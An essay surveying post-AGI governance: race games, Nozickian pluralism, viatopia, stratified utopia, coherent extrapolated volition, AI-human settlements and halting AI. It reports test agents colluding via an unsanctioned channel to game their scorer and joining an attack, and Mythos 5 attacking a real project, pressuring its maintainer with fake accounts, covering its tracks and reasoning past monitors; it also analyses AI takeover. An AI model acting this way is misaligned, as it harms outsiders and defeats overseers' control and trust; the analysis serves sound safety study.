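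When c is 8, each country does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and end up with 62 instead of 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When c is above 12, neither country gains by breaking a truce in which both are careful. But a country that expects its rival to go fast should go fast too, since 50 is better than 38. Shared fear of a catastrophe therefore isn't enough to keep both careful, and each side also needs to be able to check on the other.

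This last result depends on the assumption that one fast country creates as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. If c were 8 with one fast country and 25 with two, a country facing a fast rival would get 50 by staying careful and only 45 by going fast too. It would then stay careful, which would give the rival a reason to go fast first.

In a longer version, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p. Until it arrives, each country earns ordinary returns from its AI: C if both are careful, F if it alone goes fast. With fixed strategies, the truce holds if

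((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c at 8, the middle bracket equals 4. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, being careful has to earn only 0.44 more per round than going fast alone. If the chance is 80 percent, it has to earn 16 more. In the dilemma case, a truce therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. The countries can strengthen it by threatening to go fast permanently after any breach. When AGI still seems far off, the threat works as long as being careful together earns more than racing together, which is a much easier condition to meet. The countries must still be able to detect a breach.

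Root (2026) is gloomier in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation brings the most growth, yet both sides choose sabotage. Repeated play, the prospect of decisive new weapons and the chance to strike first all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. Self-interested rivals might thus settle into some sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict, but in Root's game both would be better off without it.

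In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, risk rises when rivals know more about each other's capabilities. Abraham and colleagues want more verification of how carefully rivals behave, so the two models don't necessarily conflict. But inspectors who check safety procedures would probably learn about capabilities too, so a treaty would need ways to verify safety without revealing capabilities. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI is the dangerous one and that faster development could improve stability by ending it. Her argument is strongest if AGI leaves the powers roughly equal, since otherwise the ambiguity might end with one of them in charge.

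### Do many AI agents check one another?

Some people hope that in a multipolar world with thousands or millions of AI agents at work, agents would notice and oppose any others that misbehaved. An incident in July 2026 is a bad sign for the simplest version of this idea. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each agent was supposed to be isolated in its own computing environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel and worked together for days to trick the system that scored them. METR reported in August that about 700 joined an attack on another company's platform.

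The agents came from one developer and had much the same task, so they shared an interest in a good score. Agents of rival states would have reasons to expose one another, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they would collude. But it does show that many copies of similar systems don't act as independent checks, even when they run in separate environments. Two powers with a billion agents each are best counted as two parties, and even two may be too many if they train their AI on much the same data, because their systems could share the same faults.

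The incident also fits Mazarr's expectation that early dangers will come as separate accidents, with no sudden shift in world power. At least one agent judged the others' actions malicious and refused to take part, but the attack went ahead. For agents to hold one another in check, those that object would need a way to alert people who can intervene in time.

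## Many communities under shared rules

A balance of power can stop one state or company from ruling the others, but it does little for the people inside each of them. Liberal pluralists start with those people. They hold that nobody, however wise or well-meaning, may impose a way of life on others, and that this applies even to a superintelligence that is sure it knows what is good. Their main safeguard is exit rights, the guaranteed freedom to leave a community and its rules. If people can always leave, they only have to build institutions under which groups with different values can live side by side, rather than work out the right values before powerful AI arrives.

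Liberal pluralists don't value variety for its own sake. As *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains, they would have no objection if everyone freely settled on the same way of life, but would object if stronger groups had squeezed out the alternatives.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The position owes most to the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he argued that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. Because that sounds uninspiring, the last part of the book presents the minimal state as a "framework for utopia". *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, recounts how Nozick named about forty people, including Socrates, the Buddha, Picasso and Elizabeth Taylor, and asked whether one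 kind of life could be best for all of them.

He thought not, and proposed that people should be free to found, join and leave communities of any kind. Communities within this libertarian framework needn't be libertarian themselves. One could abolish private property, another could put worship at the centre of public life, and perhaps none would want capitalism. The framework excludes only visions that depend on forcing people to take part.

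Nozick backed this up with a thought experiment, which the philosopher Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*. Suppose everyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants can do the same, so anyone who can imagine a better world leaves for it. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Everyone in a stable world therefore thinks it is the best one possible, and because people's standards differ, there will be many such worlds. In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds, and a community that nobody wants to leave is the best its members can think of.

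The model's test covers only institutions, so a community could pass it while its members are miserable for other reasons. Bader finds that none of Nozick's arguments in this part of the book fully establishes the minimal state. For welfare, the weakest step is the inference that a community is best for its members because nobody leaves, which holds only if people lose nothing by leaving and nobody uses force.

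### What the freedom to leave requires

Exit rights guarantee a member of a community a welfare of at least w − c, where w is her welfare in the best alternative community and c is what she would lose in moving there. Suppose w is 60, on a scale where zero is a neutral life, and she would lose 25 in friends, language and savings. She will stay as long as her welfare at home is above 35. A community can therefore treat its members badly and keep them all if the alternatives are poor or members would lose a lot by moving.

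Someone who is free to leave her community also needs another that will take her. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revives Nozick's idea of many communities under shared rules for a world with AGI, and adds a right of entry and a right to start new communities. Because states already own nearly all the land, Ramsahoye considers charter cities (new cities with their own laws) the closest thing we have now to a right to start communities. He considers today's world closer to a collection of closed societies than to Nozick's framework.

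AI could also undermine exit by shaping what members want. In Nozick's thought experiment, nobody may specify what the inhabitants of an imagined world want, because then anyone could fill a world with people who love it. Ramsahoye points out that a state with advanced AI might do this by creating members whose values suit it from the start. Nobody would leave, so the lack of departures would not be evidence of how well they lived.

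Some beings can't leave on their own. A digital mind can move only if somebody else agrees to run it, and whoever controls its current computer could pause it before it asked. Farm animals can't ask to leave. A community with a billion animals at a welfare level of −20 would satisfy every exit rule as long as its human members were content. On suffering-focused views, this may be the arrangement's worst defect, and correcting it would require an outsider who can overrule the community on these beings' behalf, even when none of them has complained.

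### The enforcer nobody can leave

Rulers can benefit from preventing people from leaving their communities, so the right to leave needs an enforcer strong enough to overrule them. Communities can't be free to leave the enforcer's authority, because a community that did could then trap its members. When Britain left the European Union, Britons lost the right to settle in nearly all the other member states, even if they had voted to stay. Secure exit rights therefore require a singleton (a single highest authority), though one with narrow powers. Liberals have long given this role to the state, but after AGI the enforcer could be far stronger relative to an ordinary community than a state is relative to a village.

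The difficulty is that each of the enforcer's duties tends to grow.

| Duty | Power it needs | How the power could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep exits open | To enter any community and overrule its leaders | Ruling that a strict religious schooling traps children |
| Stop conquest | Superior force, and inspection of AI and weapons | Treating persuasion as conquest |
| Give leavers somewhere to go | Land, computers or money to hand out | Taxing communities more and more |
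| Fund what nearly everybody values | A general power to tax | Choosing which goods count |

Nozick foresaw what he called imperialistic utopians, people who want "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community" (Econlib, *Subversive Innovation*). Ramsahoye's article shows how far a response to them might go. Ramsahoye prefers voluntary cooperation but, if persuasive technology outpaces people's defences, would exclude expansionist cultures from the framework or even eliminate them, which would let the enforcer decide which cultures may exist.

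The table includes the power to tax because of an argument in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy of simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy used for something everyone wants, such as new civilisations of happy people, and doesn't value other people's copies. If they all make copies, each gets 1,000 units of value. If they all fund the shared good, each gets 1,000,000. But a person who makes copies while the others fund the shared good gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, so everyone has an incentive to make copies. Forethought suspects that even superintelligent negotiators would struggle to solve this by voluntary contract, and tentatively favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax. Nozick's minimal state levies no taxes and charges its clients for protection. Whether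 the enforcer should stay that small depends partly on how much people will still want in common.

Competition can't keep the enforcer's powers narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* compares his minimal state to a business with a board, shareholders and clients but no competitors, and notes that only political or constitutional limits could restrain it. Nozick doesn't mention any. A protection company might bind itself to such limits to attract clients, but that incentive disappears once it has no competitors. The limits would have to be in place before then, in a form the company couldn't change.

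One way to restrain the enforcer is to divide control of it among the communities, with shared switches like those proposed for AGI projects. Giving the enforcer a new power could require the consent of nearly all the communities, while a third of them could be enough to suspend an existing power. But if a third of the communities were holding their members captive, they would vote to suspend the enforcer's power to make communities let people leave. That power would need to be exempt from suspension, so the communities could not use this check if the enforcer abused it.

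Communities that can easily defend themselves would also limit the enforcer, because they would need less protection and be harder to bully. In a part of Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal describes a "symmetry problem". The borders and information filters that keep out a hostile culture also keep members in and shut out ideas that might make them want to leave. A useful defence would block an invasion but let one person leave with their belongings. Nobody knows whether such selective defences are possible. If they aren't, the enforcer must be able to break through every community's defences so that people can leave, and nothing physical would stop it from doing so for other reasons.

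Having an AI with a short, fixed code enforce the shared rules would remove human ambition from enforcement but would give the AI the final say. Dividing control of enforcement seems safer, provided the communities set this up while they are still strong enough to refuse. Under any design, someone would still have to judge who counts as a member and whether a child or a digital mind is free to leave.

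### Putting off the final choice

Nozick also argued that if one kind of community were best for everybody, people would have to discover it by trying many, and the framework would be the best way to search. People who don't regard liberty as the highest value can therefore still support pluralism if they think nobody knows enough yet to choose a permanent future.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before committing to one. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) generalises the idea, making the long reflection one possible form of an intermediate state called viatopia. MacAskill defines viatopia as a state of society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". He compares a society in this state to a teenager who doesn't know what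 career to choose but knows that a good education will keep many open.

MacAskill's "viatopia" would be a society with whatever is useful for nearly any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, let better arguments win over time, and have institutions stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them. MacAskill contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias tend to horrify later generations, and protopianism gives no guidance when a society must choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser and safer.

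That last condition is already close to lock-in. The long reflection also faces the paradox of waypoint futures: making the world safe enough for reflection may require decisions that people wanted to put off, such as who may settle space. Doing nothing would also settle those decisions, in favour of whoever moved fastest.

The paradox is weaker for decisions that can lapse. When a fifty-year ban on sending settlers beyond the solar system ends, the galaxies are still unclaimed, but permission to send them can't be withdrawn once fast probes have left. Societies that want to keep their options open should therefore prefer temporary bans to permanent grants. The UN's failure to hold its promised Charter review suggests that the authority enforcing the bans is harder to make temporary.

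The more people would learn by waiting, the more it is worth risking that an interim regime becomes permanent. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of choosing well now and an 80 percent chance after reflection, and that an interim regime that becomes permanent is worth nothing. Waiting is then better as long as the chance of the regime becoming permanent is below 1 − 0.3/0.8, or 62.5 percent. If reflection would raise the chance of choosing well only to 40 percent, the limit falls to 25 percent.

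There are reasons to expect the smaller gain. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suspect that most people would see no point in such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves alien. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical thought would lead them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. Similarly, politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Delay would also harm people now alive, some of whom would die waiting for cures that faster progress might have brought. If only people now alive count morally, a period of reflection longer than their lives would offer little beyond safety.

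### Near resources and distant ones

People might not need to agree on values if different resources can satisfy different values. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, proposes giving nearby resources to "mundane" values and distant ones to "exotic" values. A human-sized share of resources can satisfy mundane values, such as family, friends, parties and sacred places. Exotic values, such as maximising total welfare, scale with resources, so twice as many galaxies are twice as good. Earth might then be much like today but without factory farming or extreme poverty. The next regions might contain people who live for centuries or have mechanical bodies, and the farthest might hold vast numbers of blissful minds unlike ours.

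In the essay's example, a mundane side and an exotic side divide nearby and distant resources. If the exotic side gets a share x of the nearby resources and a share y of the distant ones, the mundane side's value is 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) and the exotic side's is x + 100y.

| Division | Mundane side | Exotic side |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets the near, exotic side the far | 100 | 100 |
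| Mundane side gets the far, exotic side the near | 1 | 1 |
| Mundane side gets everything | 101 | 0 |
| Exotic side gets everything | 0 | 101 |

Dividing by distance gives each side 100 out of a possible 101, or 99 percent. A war with even odds would give each side an expected 50.5, before counting the damage. Bargaining, trade or a ruler who held both kinds of values could lead to this division.

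The essay nevertheless puts the chance of such a future at only about 5 percent. It multiplies a 75 percent chance that resources go to those who value them most, a 50 percent chance that both kinds of values have comparable influence by then, a 45 percent chance that they still favor different things, and a 30 percent chance that the division lasts. In a society ruled by one side, or by a misaligned AI that wants the stars for itself, the ruler would have no need to bargain.

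The gains also shrink if the mundane side starts to care about distant resources. Suppose it values them at w instead of 1. Dividing resources by distance still gives it 100, but the most it could get is now 100 + w. At w = 50 it gets two thirds of that maximum, and above w = 100 it would rather have half of everything. The mundane side could start to value distant resources this way if people compete for status by owning galaxies, or tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible without setting a limit. When both sides value all resources in the same proportions, no change in the division can make one better off without making the other worse off.

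Some disputes are about a single place, so giving communities territory in distant galaxies would not settle them. Many Jews, for example, would mourn if the Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, many Muslims would mourn the loss of the Al-Aqsa Mosque, and both buildings belong on the same hill.

Other people object to what happens on the other side's territory. Suppose the exotic side hates wild animal suffering so much that it values leaving nature as it is on Earth at −150. Dividing by distance would then give it 100 − 150 = −50, while an even fight is worth (101 − 150)/2 = −24.5, so it might prefer to fight. The essay replies that people with such views usually care about scale, and would worry more about suffering in distant galaxies than on one planet. The two sides might also find a better deal, such as preserving ecosystems while reducing the pain in them. Center on Long-Term Risk's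 *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes this argument about deep ecologists and animal welfarists, and expects compromise to beat an even fight unless the two sides' values are complete opposites.

Threats are more dangerous, because people can use their knowledge of what others value to coerce them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does, gives up some of his resources. If bad lives count for much more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value the bargain created. The enforcer would also have to prevent these threats.

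Stratified utopia also conflicts with exit rights. The essay proposes "firewalls" that keep people in the inner regions from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life doesn't seem trivial to them. People who have never heard of the outer regions can't ask to move there, even if they would live much longer and better lives there. To make up for this, the essay suggests moving people outwards when they die if they would agree on reflection, but somebody else would have to judge whether they would.

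## AI systems that make the decisions

Moving people to a different part of a stratified universe "if they would agree on reflection" requires someone or something to judge what they would agree to. Some proposals give that job to an AI system, along with the final say on many other decisions.

### From adviser to final authority

An AI adviser makes recommendations, and a person decides. An AI with delegated powers acts by itself within limits, and a person can overrule it or withdraw the powers. An AI has final authority if its goals prevail whenever they conflict with a person's order.

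AI systems can easily go from advising officials to making the decisions without anyone noticing. An official who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, so many will go through unread. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are already centres of power alongside people, states and companies, because they screen job applicants, settle loan applications and steer what people read. Government agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, but the law on delegation and judicial review is still designed for human officials who can give reasons.

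A legislature could formally cross the second boundary without deciding whether AI systems have minds or morals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal from moral agency. Corporations own property and sign contracts whether or not they are moral agents, and nothing in the formal concept of legal personhood rules out giving a machine similar standing. But if the legislature can repeal the law, and the AI would let it, the law only delegates power. The AI has final authority once nobody can reverse the arrangement. People might also lose their influence gradually, without any formal handover.

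### Why anyone would want this

One argument for letting AI systems make decisions is that one system can treat like cases alike, while two judges may punish the same crime differently. But its mistakes would be consistent too. Suppose each of 1,000 judges gets a different 5 percent of cases wrong, and an AI gets only 2 percent wrong, but always in the same kind of case. People with that kind of case would get the wrong decision every time, and appealing to another copy of the system would not help.

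An AI might also have no private interests. It has no relatives to enrich and no election to win, which matters a great deal if the alternative is a world authority that an ambitious politician could capture. The argument assumes that training gave the AI no unintended goals and that its developers didn't build their own goals into it.

The third argument is that an AI could understand what people want better than they can express it. People are inconsistent and short-sighted, and they often ask for things they regret getting. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want rather than what they ask for.

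### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI would work out the volition of everyone alive by asking what they would want under four conditions:

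- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, so that they noticed better plans and heard more arguments.
- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include the murder.
- They had grown up further together, since people change their minds by living and arguing with others.

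A person's extrapolated wishes can be a poor guide in three ways, which Yudkowsky calls "spread," "muddle" and "distance." Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred could turn into several quite different people. Muddle is self-contradiction. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wishes to the person as he is today. Fred would readily agree with wishes at a short distance but find those at a long distance incomprehensible.

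The AI then looks for coherence, which is strong agreement between many people's volitions that are neither muddled nor spread, with no strong disagreement. It considers how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He gives no formula, but if the minority felt ten times as strongly and muddle halved the majority's weight, the minority would have a weight of 10 × 10 = 100 and the majority 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30.

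Under the proposal, the AI should leave things alone where people's volitions don't cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of people who agree that they don't want humanity destroyed but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would prevent the destruction and let people order their own pizza.

Approving something takes more agreement than vetoing it. Out of 1,000 possible futures, vetoing one leaves 999 open, while steering humanity into one closes off the rest, so a mistaken veto usually does much less harm. Distance and spread should also weaken approvals faster than vetoes. If our remote future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this might be no reason to make people eat cheesecake now, but probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying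 existing cheesecakes.

He qualified this rule almost at once. He had designed the process as a starting point, or "initial dynamic", mainly to find out what process people would want in its place. If every change needed very broad agreement, humanity might never get beyond the programmers' first attempt. He therefore decided that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the whole process, and he kept the rules on coherence and influence only as long as they didn't prevent such a rewrite.

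If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. It should do the same if it finds that it can't predict human moral judgements, or that people wouldn't want a machine to predict them. This is meant to make failure visible and harmless, but it works only for failures that the AI can detect, so an AI that confidently misreads people would carry on.

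Yudkowsky doesn't recommend extrapolating everybody's volition as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. According to Arbital, a project should first build an AI for some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and people could agree beforehand to give the second AI that goal.

### Personal agents that bargain

In a decentralised version, each person or small group has an AI agent that works out what they want and negotiates with other people's agents. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* mentions bargaining and simulated democratic deliberation as ways to settle conflicts. No single system makes the final decision, so this version is much closer to liberal pluralism than Yudkowsky's.

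The two versions can reach the same decision and still leave people in different positions. Suppose five people in a hundred would each value an end to factory farming at 40, and the other 95 would each lose 1. The total gain is 200 and the total loss is 95, so a process that weighs strength of feeling would end it. Bargaining agents would represent only the people, not the animals. They would also end it, but the five would have to pay the others at least 95 in total, which they couldn't do if they were poor.

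Decentralised extrapolation is also bad at catching mistakes that everybody shares. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate far enough to find which present customs will horrify us later, as slavery does now, but a personal agent might just pursue its owner's present values more efficiently. And an agent that talks to its owner all day may shape the preferences it is supposed to represent.

Yudkowsky rejects individual volition as a starting point, though he could accept it as an end state. A collective process can decide to give each person a separate wish, but people who started with separate wishes couldn't use them to change the rules by which the wishes interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. They would also have to define an individual. An infant's volition, extrapolated in isolation, might not include growing into a normal adult. His argument is good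 against rules that nobody can amend but weaker against personal agents under ordinary law, which a legislature could still change.

### Settlements between humans and AI systems

People might also end up with AI systems that have their own goals and are too powerful to overrule. Humanity could then try to settle for a limited share of the universe in exchange for safety within that share.

Humanity's bargaining power would come mostly from the period before the AI was dominant, when people could refuse to release it or threaten a conflict that would ruin both sides. Suppose the AI values the whole universe at 100, and an attempt to take it by force would fail 10 percent of the time and leave the AI with nothing. The attempt would be worth 90 to the AI on average, while a deal that gives humans 1 percent would be worth 99, so the AI should accept the deal.

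Years later the AI can no longer lose, and breaking the deal would gain it 1. States whose relative power is shifting face a less extreme form of this problem when they bargain. *Mapping Positive Visions* lists reasons why the AI might keep its word anyway, and one is reputation. If the AI expects to meet other powerful agents, its treatment of humans would be good evidence of whether it keeps promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it will meet agents who would refuse a promise-breaker trade worth 30. Breaking the deal then loses it an expected 1.5, which is more than it gains. Had humans held out for 10 percent, the AI would gain more than it lost by breaking the deal. A small share is therefore safer than a large one, and even a small share of the universe could be far more than people have now.

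A more speculative argument is that the AI might honour human interests because of how it reasons about agents elsewhere that it will never have contact with. This argument depends on disputed claims in decision theory.

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows whether such other agents exist. The main objection is that if people can't read the AI's mind, they can't tell whether it will keep the deal, and if they can read it that well, they could probably have built an aligned AI and would need no deal. This argument may be too simple, since checking whether a system intends to keep one promise could be easier than giving it all the right values. But if the AI is vastly more intelligent than people, there may be little negotiation, with the AI proposing terms that people either accept or reject.

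The humans' share might matter less for welfare than the AI's 99 percent. On the total view, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the AI filled its share with minds whose lives are worth living, which the humans might not have thought to ask about.

### Whose preferences count

Yudkowsky would have AI act on the extrapolated wishes of all humans now alive. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. The extrapolated humans could choose to include animals or the dead if they thought it right, whereas including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent. Animals and digital minds would therefore depend on human sympathy. Arbital argues that even a small minority with strong feelings would probably protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting them once superintelligence had made everyone rich.

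Commenters on Arbital disagreed that equal weight for living humans was the obvious choice. Some people might want to count everyone who has ever lived, or weight people by their present influence. Equal weights also take a lot of influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, which could provoke the conflict that equal weights are meant to prevent.

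How the process settles disagreements matters as much as who takes part. In the original form of Bostrom's "parliamentary" model, delegates for different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives a small group with cruel aims great bargaining power. If 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the random choice has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for the others. They would rather hand over every resource than risk it, so 1 percent of humanity could take the whole future. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this rules out a randomly chosen decision-maker as the fallback. He added that anyone who would miss the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to build the system.

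A majority could also want to mistreat others. Suppose 90 percent of people, even after ideal reflection, would be happy to own artificial beings as slaves. Arbital suggests separately extrapolating what the project's contributors would want after such reflection, and giving them a single yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. This might save the artificial beings, but it gives the contributors a veto over what humanity would want, and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving programmers a larger vote than anyone else.

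### Can anyone check it, or take the power back?

People can't check an extrapolation of their own wishes by asking whether they agree with it, because it is meant to show what they would think if they were wiser. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us. He thinks most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An example on Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build a system to extrapolate their wishes, look at the result, and reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. But if they don't check the result, a programming error might kill them all.

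One compromise is a "Last Judge", a single person who sees the predicted outcome and can only answer "proceed" or "stop". Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the extrapolation is faulty, and the judge stops 70 percent of faulty outcomes but also, out of shock, 40 percent of good ones. There is then a 6 percent chance that a faulty outcome goes ahead and a 48 percent chance that a good one does, so the chance that whatever goes ahead is faulty falls from 20 to about 11 percent. Trying again after each refusal has limited value because, as Arbital notes, if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

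Yudkowsky argues that the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. But a system that had misread those wishes could also miss the wish to be rid of it. A switch that people control doesn't have this weakness, though it works only while the AI can't disable it and people can still manage without the AI. Whoever holds a working switch also has the final say, so the safeguard most people would want would make the AI a delegate rather than the final authority.

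### Deciding for oneself

People might lose something valuable by letting an AI make decisions for them, even if it understood everyone correctly. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes a view on which individual and collective agency is part of well-being and also helps people cope with moral uncertainty. On this view, handing decisions even to well-aligned AI makes the future worse, and developers should build tutors and thinking tools instead of autonomous agents.

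How much people's welfare falls when they lose control to AI systems depends on how much agency contributes to it. Suppose a person's welfare is 60, and 15 of that comes from running their own life. An AI ruler that took away all of that control would have to raise the rest from 45 to more than 60 to leave the person better off, which a cure for most diseases might do. But if nothing else counts toward welfare without agency, no cure would be enough.

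Yudkowsky shares some of the worry. He cites *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people from all harm and care nothing for their liberty, as an example of what to avoid. He imagines the AI might set a few background rules, like new laws of nature, and leave people to live their lives within them. As people grew wiser, their actual decisions would count for more, until they were in effect voting directly, though the AI would judge when they were wise enough.

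### The July 2026 test

Current systems provide some evidence on whether AI would act on its stated judgement. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

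In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. Fourie adds that when someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody was harmed. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute found out when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

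Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the worst run in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and added to the summary of its work up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. When a further section told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

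Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the size of this gap between what models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. The one model that didn't attack, Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

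Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers also have. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. It makes oversight harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse. After an earlier incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason. It says its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

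In Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The test covered only hacking tasks, with safeguards off, and a model might behave differently when running a benefits office. The instruction not to attack was also in a summary rather than in a user's order. Still, anyone who wants to give AI the final say has to know that it will act on the values it professes, and experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues show that asking it is a poor way to find out.

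### Positions that put human control first

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company wants human control to come before capability, autonomy and completing the task. Its models would have to accept shutdown and give up on any task they could finish only by getting round the rules. Mythos 5 did the opposite in July. But Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft, and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

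OpenAI gives its models more room to interpret instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how the models should behave, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. The models should serve what people value, and an instruction is normally the best evidence of that. In Yudkowsky's terms, this allows a short extrapolation, such as bringing Fred the box with the diamond. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, because people are too fond of meddling in others' lives in the name of helping them.

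The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027.

An agreement to keep humans in control would rule out AI with final authority, and perhaps also a settlement that gave AI systems most of the universe. It would not specify which humans should be in control. OpenAI, which sets the limits for its own models, would satisfy it, and so would a dictator whose AI obeyed every order.

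## Stopping short of superintelligence

World governments, rival powers, federations of communities and AI rulers would all depend on safeguards that nobody has tested against a superintelligence. Some people therefore want to halt AI development, or cap it below that level, until somebody shows that such a safeguard works. Governments can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo a takeover by a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

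*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls the view behind this argument the extinction doctrine. It holds that people will probably lose control of superintelligence for good. The rival dominance doctrine holds that whoever builds superintelligence first controls it and can rule the world. The replacement doctrine holds that AI takes over many jobs but leaves states and economies recognisable. The paper lists risk estimates from 0 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through 10 to 25 percent (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic) to more than 95 percent (Yudkowsky).

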